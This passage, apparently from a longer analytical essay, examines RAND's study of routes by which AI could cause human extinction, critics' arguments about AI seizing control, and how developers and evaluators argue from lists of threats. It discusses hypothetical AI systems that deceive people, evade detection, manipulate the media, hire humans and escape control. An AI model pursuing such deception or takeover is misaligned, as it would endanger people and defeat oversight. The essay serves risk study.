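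Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely challenging to carry out. But the verdicts in the table mostly cover each method separately, and the report concedes that a capable attacker might combine several. It also warns that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural catastrophe. Humans survived natural hazards for most of the past 200,000 years with a far smaller population than today's, which is some comfort. But those people already knew how to live without industry, and their climate had not just been severely damaged.

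### Are the four capabilities necessary?

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection

In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that without all four requirements, the AI's "extinction project would fail", and he doesn't limit this claim to particular routes. In the report passage that The Sociable quotes, the researchers are more careful, writing that extinction isn't plausible without an actor who intends it "in the three scenarios examined in this study". That supports a claim about three routes, and nothing in Vermeer's account or the quoted passages extends it to others.

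It isn't clear that each of the three routes needs all four. The Sociable also lists the requirements for two of the routes separately, and they differ.

| Capability | Required for the pandemic? | Required for the greenhouse gases? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on the physical world | Yes | Yes |
| Running without human maintainers | Yes | Not listed |
| Deceiving people or hiding | Not listed | Yes |

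The last capability may be implicit for the pandemic, since an AI system without capable robots would need people's help. The gap for the greenhouse gases is harder to explain, because gases that last for centuries would keep warming the planet even if the AI stopped running. The four capabilities look like a combined list of everything that at least one route requires. Only the first two are clearly necessary even for these routes.

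The objective is the most disputed of the four. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI can cause a catastrophe without intending to harm people, for example through a badly specified goal or competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, mention a possible route in which AI hoards the world's resources and deprives people of food, housing and medicine. An AI system could do that while pursuing some other goal.

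People have exterminated other species without intending to. In the nineteenth century, billions of passenger pigeons lived across half of North America, and hunters and loggers wiped them out. Their extinction shows that a species isn't guaranteed to survive just because it is numerous and nobody is trying to exterminate it. It doesn't show that the same could happen to people, because people can plan and store food and pigeons couldn't.

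Vermeer reasonably answers that a by-product of some other project would probably miss a few remote communities, and that somebody would have to want them dead to go after them. Sienicki and Sienicki partly agree, since they insist that an argument for extinction must explain why dispersed people couldn't adapt and survive. Unlike RAND, they think there could be explanations other than intent. If the planet became uninhabitable, remote communities would die too, whatever the cause.

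The second capability is the most clearly necessary, because nothing kills people without some physical effect. But it is so broad that it rules out little. An AI system that can pay or persuade people to act for it already has this capability to some degree.

Even if all four conditions were necessary on every route, that wouldn't show that the risk is low. Extinction would be no more likely than the arrival of an AI system that meets all four, but Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build one, "perhaps even unintentionally." He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen that it can scheme and deceive. The list is more useful as a guide to what to watch for. For example, as long as power stations and data centres need human workers, an AI that started a pandemic would probably be shut down by its effects before it could reach the last survivors.

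### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, replied a month later with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. It said the researchers had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves, which it called "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology."

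This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the three routes as a complete list. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, *Extinction of the human species*, names other possible causes from the research literature, such as a catastrophic physics accident. He also warns that events extreme enough to cause extinction have been very rare or unprecedented, so experts have little experience to help them judge which causes matter.

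The Observatory's other objection is that the team started with ways to cause extinction rather than ways to take control. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI system could likewise take control by showing that resistance was hopeless, or by manipulating the media so that few people wanted to resist. It could also steal money and hire people to do what it needs. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

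The Dutch example shows that a country can lose control of its affairs with few deaths, but 0.01% is a poor measure of how much force that takes. That figure leaves out everyone killed in the four days of fighting before the bombing. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb other cities, and an AI system would need some equivalent of that army.

A bigger problem for the argument is that most Dutch people survived the occupation, which ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. An AI system in control of the whole world would face no outside army, so its rule might last much longer. But to get from lost control to extinction, the Observatory still needs a reason why the AI would want people dead or let them die, and its own phrase for this step is "if desired". Its argument therefore still requires something close to RAND's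 first capability.

Control would make the other three capabilities much easier to obtain. A system that governed people could order them to build their robot replacements, and it would have less need to hide. The Observatory's argument therefore leaves the list of capabilities mostly intact but seriously weakens the claim that extinction would be immensely challenging, because RAND's estimate of the difficulty assumes that people are still free to resist.

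*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, starts with how AI could gain control, and lists stages where RAND lists weapons. In their sequence, people build an AI system that can improve itself, and it becomes far more intelligent than they are. It then gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world) and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Because the model doesn't specify how the AI would cause the catastrophe, it can't leave out a weapon. But like RAND's list, it can be incomplete, since it leaves out every route in which AI does not improve itself in this way, such as a slow handover of power to many ordinary systems.

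### "Cite a counterexample"

Some readers of the Observatory's reply weren't satisfied. One wrote that it would have been better with a concrete example. Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools for killing everyone, so a critic should start by citing a strategy that RAND had missed. This familiar demand for a mechanism has some force here because a scenario could refute RAND's hypothesis.

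The same reader accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, arguing that losing control to an AI system doesn't make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The Observatory replied that it does make killing everyone easier, because whoever controls a population can, for example, turn one part of it against another or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. Historical genocides show that this takes little technology. An AI system with permanent control could also wait as long as it liked.

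That answer outlines a fourth kind of route. Governments have murdered large parts of the populations under their control, which is a precedent for the last stage, though none has come close to killing everyone on Earth. The first stage, in which an AI system gains control of every country, has no precedent, and the answer doesn't explain how it would happen. The outline doesn't meet the standard of RAND's hypothesis, which requires a scenario that is conclusively a threat. But it shows that the three routes may not be the only ones, because nobody at RAND had argued that they were.

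The charge of moving the goalposts is right in one respect. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but never regain influence over the future. Someone who considers disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction may not care whether extinction follows. RAND's team deliberately studied only extinction, so it can't be faulted for leaving disempowerment out, but its findings give no reason to worry less about disempowerment.

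Critics have some excuse for being vague. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reports. A detailed scenario might also help someone carry it out, and Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately omit such detail. But Vermeer described three routes and the main obstacle on each without giving instructions, and critics could describe a fourth at the same level of detail.

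Another commenter proposed asking sceptics how many people an AI system could kill at most, then asking them to improve on their plan. This resembles Kaplan's advice to imagine that you want to make something go wrong. It might produce new routes to extinction, but a plan that kills a million people is still far from one that kills everyone, because the RAND team found that the last few thousand people would be the hardest to reach.

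### From "very hard" to "highly unlikely"

In Scientific American, Vermeer concludes that it would be "very hard—though not completely out of the realm of possibility" for AI to cause extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported this under a headline that AI "probably won't kill us all" and described his view as "highly unlikely". It also listed climate change among the unlikely routes, although greenhouse gases were the only route the RAND report called a true extinction threat.

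Something difficult can still be likely to happen. Climbing Everest is very hard, but hundreds of people do it every year because many try, and they have oxygen and guides. The probability depends on who makes the attempt, how often and with what help, and RAND's team did not estimate any of these for AI.

Critics made the same substitution. The Observatory wrote that the team had found extinction "highly unlikely" by all three routes, which is wrong for greenhouse gases and goes beyond what the team concluded about disease. It correctly noted that the full report is more worrying than Vermeer's short article. The report considers three ways AI might cause nuclear war, and the Observatory says that two count as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of them.

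The Sociable described the study as war games and "simulations", which might suggest that an AI system had tried to cause extinction and failed. Vermeer describes only analysis by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician.

Vermeer's policy advice goes further than his findings. He rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be the right choice, but the three routes don't support it. Whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which his team declined to estimate.

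The Observatory accuses RAND of wanting to "wait and see", which is unfair to Vermeer, who recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would help against the routes he studied, whether the attacker was a machine or a person. They would do much less against an AI system that took control by some other means. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, do treat that danger as something to prepare for. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they urge governments and developers to improve how they manage safety.

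### What three routes can support

The report supports some findings about its three routes well. Its best-supported finding, though still disputed, concerns the physical limits on nuclear war. Its finding that the other two routes cannot be ruled out is useful because governments can use it to decide where to look. The four capabilities are plausible requirements for these routes taken together, but the claim that every route requires them is conjecture.

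The report doesn't support a low estimate of the total risk. Its three capable researchers found no easy route to extinction, but they chose three routes at the start instead of searching for others. They had almost no chance of discovering a fourth, so their findings give readers no reason to lower their estimate of the risk from unlisted routes.

The report doesn't support a high estimate of total risk either. The team picked three of the best-known threats to humanity, which are probably more dangerous than most. It couldn't rule out two of them, but we can infer little from that about routes to extinction that nobody has listed.

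Sceptics can still argue on other grounds that the total risk is low. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from AI that could escape and kill millions, and that he would worry more about an escaped virus. If he is right about the timing, the risk in the next few years is small for every pathway, listed or not. People can check this claim about what AI systems will soon be able to do by testing new systems as they appear.

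## How AI developers and evaluators argue from listed threats

AI companies test new systems before releasing them, but they can't test for everything, so they list ways a system might cause serious harm and test for the abilities each would require. If the system lacks those abilities, they can argue that it is safe enough to release. Like any argument from a short list, this one doesn't cover threats missing from the list. Some of the people who design these tests have tried to measure or close this gap.

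### From a scenario to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend a sequence of steps based on their work at Pattern Labs, a company that designs such tests:

1. Identify the decision that depends on the tests, such as whether to release a model.
2. Describe the threats that matter for that decision, and turn them into specific scenarios.
3. Work out which capabilities an attacker would need from the model in those scenarios.
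4. Set the level at which each capability becomes dangerous, then test whether the model reaches it.

In their example, an official worries that AI could help software developers with no security training attack power plants and other critical infrastructure. The official cares only about developers who already work at these sites. They know their target, so the model's ability to research it from outside doesn't matter. The test therefore measures whether the model can write code that spreads through a network without standard security software detecting it.

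Each narrowing is sensible but leaves out some routes. A model that fails this test might still help an outsider trick an employee into revealing a password. Gekker and colleagues concede that defining every threat beforehand "is often unfeasible" and recommend refining the list as the work goes on.

Google DeepMind reasons in a similar way about misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain that its researchers describe "the most plausible pathways to harm" and design tasks that represent the capabilities those pathways require. If the model can't do the tasks, they can offer an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. This one depends on four claims:

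- Anyone who causes severe harm with the model will use one of the pathways examined.
- Each of those pathways requires a capability that the tasks represent.
- If the model had the capability, the testers would have seen it.
- The testers didn't see it.

Only the last claim is a test result. The first depends on the list of pathways being complete. The second depends on attackers having no other way past the obstacles in each pathway, because an attacker who finds one no longer needs the capability.

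Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't cause harm with a model because the company's own staff couldn't, since an outsider may try much harder. When they test safeguards, they give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

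They also address the problem of completeness. If AI jumped in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would expect some major problem that they "failed to foresee." But they believe progress is gradual enough to let them plan for only the next few generations of models and correct mistakes along the way. This is reasonable for routes that cause minor harm before severe harm, but it doesn't help with a route that has no warning signs until a model is good enough to complete it.

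### The assumption that the list is complete

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed the assumptions behind such tests and argued that regulators should make developers defend them. The first is "comprehensive threat modeling", the assumption that evaluators have considered every way the system could cause harm, including ways that only the system itself might find.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption that their list covers the relevant threats from misuse, because evaluators only have to think of what an attacker would find. That is realistic if the attackers are amateurs, but much harder if they work for a government with more money and secret expertise. For AI systems that act on their own, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify the assumption at present, because a system may notice routes that people don't.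 In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might spot biological threats that human experts miss.

Even with a complete list, evaluators may miss some of what a model can do. On one set of security tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

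These weaknesses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a 70% chance of being dangerous by a route on the list. If it is, the tasks have an 80% chance of representing the capability it needs, and if they do, testers have an 80% chance of bringing that capability out. The tests would then catch a dangerous model only 45% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 20% would lower it to 12% after a clean result, or to 8% if the list were complete. A clean result is evidence of safety in both cases, but weaker evidence than a reader might infer from a long report of tasks the model failed.

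Companies also try to predict whether their next model will be dangerous by looking for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If every dangerous capability required one of these precursors, their absence would rule out unlisted routes to harm as well. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can yet show which abilities must come first. A single improvement could also produce a precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time, in which case the precursor would give no warning.

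### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI, the French non-profit whose method builds on Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, tries to estimate risk and treats capabilities as only one input. It has applied the method to cyberattacks, so readers can inspect its choices at each step.

Murray and colleagues begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their sources give five levels of attacker, from amateur hackers to the most capable governments, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack:

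5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations

AI developers and evaluators remove rare or implausible combinations of attacker and target, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios in detail.

| Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateur) | Businesses with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails |
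| 2 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Buying stolen passwords, then theft and extortion |
| 2 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails and password-stealing software |
| 3 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| 3 | Small businesses | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large businesses | Ransomware |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
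| 5 (leading governments) | Government, defence and communications | Spying with software that keeps changing form |

Each of these nine scenarios can stand for many of the 560 combinations, because the researchers regrouped the sectors into four kinds of target and redefined the attacks. Their coverage is therefore not simply nine out of 560, or 1.6%. The share of combinations covered is also a poor measure of the share of risk covered, since a few common attacks may cause most of the damage.

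The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. Using their models, they then estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. This result applies to those scenarios, but it is poor evidence that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack, because the researchers had already left out attacks that AI was unlikely to help with.

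Choosing by history has a different drawback, which is that it favours familiar attacks. Experts told the SaferAI team that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their selection but think it may be justified because their estimates cover only the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are likely to be a fairly small part of the risk. VulnCheck's finding that attackers use very few of the available flaws gives this some support, but the share of risk from new attacks is still an estimate, and they offer no measurement to back it up.

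### What gets lost inside a scenario

For each scenario, the SaferAI team multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI can affect all four factors. If it raised each by 20%, the damage would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. A test that measures only whether AI makes a single attack more likely to succeed would miss most of this increase.

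The team estimates an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and assuming that the attacker must complete them all. It could divide each step further into the methods an attacker might use. Smaller questions are easier to answer and show where a defence would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that this finer division "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might have allowed for when answering the broader question.

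Suppose an expert gives an attacker a 40% chance of getting into a network. The analyst then splits this step into two methods, a deceptive email with a 20% chance of working and a software flaw with a 15% chance. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32%

The missing eight percentage points come from methods that nobody listed, such as bribing an employee. If an attack has five steps and the list omits methods in the same way at each one, the estimated chance of overall success falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. The scenario is still on the list, but the estimate leaves out about two thirds of its risk.

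Analysts can correct for this with a "leak" term, the chance that a step succeeds by a method outside the model. In this example, a leak of 12% brings the figure back to 40%. The leak works like Kaplan and Garrick's category N+1 on a smaller scale, and analysts have to choose its value. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first version simple.

They limit this problem by leaving a step whole when splitting it would introduce more error than it removes. For attacks by governments, for example, they ask only how likely the attacker is to get in, because the methods are often unknown. This accounts for the missing routes only to the extent that experts allow for methods nobody has named. The mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree for a car only partly allowed for the causes it left out, so the broader question may also produce an estimate that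 is too low.

### Checking the estimates

Murray and colleagues also tested one of the experts who reviewed their estimates of risk without AI. They gave him 12 probabilities to assess, but had secretly replaced three of them, and the reasons for them, with false ones. He objected to all three. The researchers conclude that, at least for cyberattacks, the process "works as planned."

The test is a good idea that other risk analysts could copy, but three errors and one reviewer provide only weak evidence. A reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in 20. His treatment of the nine genuine estimates matters too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would also catch all three errors. The test measured whether he could spot a wrong number in front of him. To find out whether reviewers notice missing routes, the team would have to delete some scenarios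 or steps and see whether reviewers point out the gaps.

The team then estimated how much AI changes the numbers. It asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete each step with an AI system that can solve security puzzles up to a certain difficulty. Nine people did this for one scenario. For the rest, the team told language models to answer as various kinds of cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the people's, and the difference grew as the puzzles got harder.

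Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can find the specific step they disagree on. Ng's worked example has the same advantage over a 10% figure given without its steps.

Using such numbers to set limits also requires estimating how the damage from a modeled scenario relates to the total. Suppose a government will tolerate $10 billion a year in damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and analysts believe that one scenario accounts for a tenth of all such damage. They would set the limit for that scenario at $1 billion. If the scenario really accounts for a fiftieth, total damage could reach $50 billion before the scenario crosses its limit. Murray and colleagues list identifying this relationship as the first step in setting a threshold, and that step requires some knowledge of the scenarios they didn't model.

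### Starting from the system

Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues, is meant to avoid choosing scenarios in advance. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors begin with four groups of features of the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm could follow from the system being good or bad at something. They trace routes from the features to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would make them possible.

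For an AI assistant that can send emails and make payments, an analyst who starts with scenarios might list fraud by a criminal user and stop there. An assessor who starts with the ability to make payments also has to consider mistaken payments, payments a stranger tricks the assistant into making, and payments the assistant makes to buy itself more computing power. Assessors record their assumptions and place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, because they seldom have the data for an exact figure.

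The main advantage is that omissions become easier to see. A reviewer can check whether the assessors considered every feature in the index, whereas a list of nine scenarios doesn't show what is missing. However, Murray and colleagues think the framework, though systematic, could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor with limited time would then have to prune them, perhaps by the same rules that SaferAI used.

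An index can also have gaps, and someone still has to imagine what could follow from each entry. The students who applied STRIDE to software had a similar aid and still missed about two thirds of the threats on the reference list. Jackson and colleagues call Wisakanto's framework "robust and defensible", but she co-wrote their paper. A more persuasive test would have separate teams assess the same system, some starting from its features and others from scenarios, and count the serious routes to harm that only one approach found.

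### Estimates that may only be lower bounds

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They warn that if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the possible ones, the results may systematically underestimate the total risk, so many current methods may give only a lower bound. They consider such estimates useful for finding the main pathways to harm and comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting thresholds or assuring people that a system is safe, which both require an upper bound.

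They add that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is only partial even for cyberattacks, which specialists have catalogued for decades. For loss of control over an AI system, there are no past cases to catalogue.

SaferAI's estimates may not even be a lower bound, since many of its figures come from experts' guesses about how puzzle-solving ability translates into real attacks, and some of those guesses could be too high.

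A list of threats can also mislead when it is used to compare safety measures. Suppose the listed routes carry a 1% risk and the unlisted ones a further 4%. One measure halves the risk from the listed routes, while another cuts the risk from every route by a fifth. The first looks better if only the listed routes are counted, but it lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, while the second lowers it by 1.

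| Measure | Reduction the model shows | True reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the listed risk | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Cut every risk by a fifth | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

The model ranks the measures in the wrong order. A lower bound is a fair way to compare two measures that work only on the listed routes. It undervalues measures that work on many routes at once, such as restricting who can use a powerful AI model, and those may be the only protection against routes nobody has thought of.

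Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and trusting their results more when they agree. This helps with errors that differ between models. But if all the models take their attack steps from the same catalogue, their agreement is no evidence that the catalogue is complete.

### What regulators ask for and companies publish

Companies can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls on signatories both to model systemic risks and to estimate them. Murray and colleagues list four such risks from the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

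The Code asks for "state of the art" modelling methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. This is awkward for a regulator because, if the best available methods give only a lower bound on total risk, a company could use them properly and still not know whether that risk is acceptable.

Companies publish little that would help an outsider judge the risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or the steps by which a harm might occur. One of Meta's scenarios is an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company network without human help. None of the 12 had published probabilities or severity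 scores for its risks.

All 12 developers scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. Nine of them monitor two to four kinds of risk, and most don't explain why they left others out. But Cohere says it excludes the risk that AI systems will act or copy themselves without human control because studies of this risk often lack "clear theoretical threat models". Cohere may be right to spend its effort elsewhere, but the lack of a clear model doesn't show that the risk is small.

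The scores have some limitations. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, or did at the time, and took their criteria from a framework it had helped develop. They describe the standard as aspirational. They also read only the formal policies, so a company that searches for new risks without promising to do so gets no credit. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had assessed. But their finding that none of the 12 companies had published probabilities doesn't depend on how strictly they scored. Without published scenarios and probabilities, nobody outside a company can check how much its list covers.

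### When nobody can rule out the danger

Under the usual argument, a company whose tests find no dangerous capability goes ahead, even if it can't show that the tests covered enough. Barnett and Thiergart propose placing the burden of proof on the developer instead. Companies would publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and regulators could halt development if the justification was inadequate.

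| Result | Usual chain | Burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find a dangerous capability | Add safeguards or stop | Stop until the precautions are adequate |
| Tests find nothing, and the company shows that they cover the threats | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Tests find nothing, but the company can't show that they cover the threats | Go ahead | Stop |

The two rules differ only in the last row, where most of the companies in SaferAI's review would probably fall. OpenAI used the language of this kind of rule in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model had reached the critical level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A company that acts on such a statement does so because it can't prove the model is safe, even if it has no proof that the model is dangerous.

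Putting the burden of proof on developers has the advantage of giving them a reason to look for unlisted routes, because they need a thorough search to proceed. In the usual chain of argument, searching harder can only turn up reasons for delay.

It is hard to decide how much proof to require. "Cannot rule out" applies to both a 1% chance and a 60% chance, so a rule based on those words alone would treat them alike. Barnett and Thiergart want high-risk development to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". But they also write that nobody can feasibly justify complete coverage of the threats from future AI systems that act on their own. Read strictly, their rule would halt the development of such systems until better methods existed, whatever the tests found.

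Opponents can fairly call such a halt a ban and ask its supporters to defend it as one. It also resembles the security advice that Herley criticised, because no test result could show that the halt was unnecessary. Gekker and colleagues also worry that overly strict tests can restrict useful models for no benefit and make people less likely to believe a later warning.

Supporters could meet part of this objection by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy them. They might accept evidence that a team of evaluators had found nearly all the routes others had hidden to test it, or proof that a system has no access to anything it would need to cause severe harm. They could also ask for limits on a system rather than a halt. Shah and colleagues plan to treat a powerful AI system like an employee who can't be trusted, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does, in case their efforts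 to make it safe have failed. A company can set such limits without knowing which route the system or an attacker would take, but it still has to show that they work.
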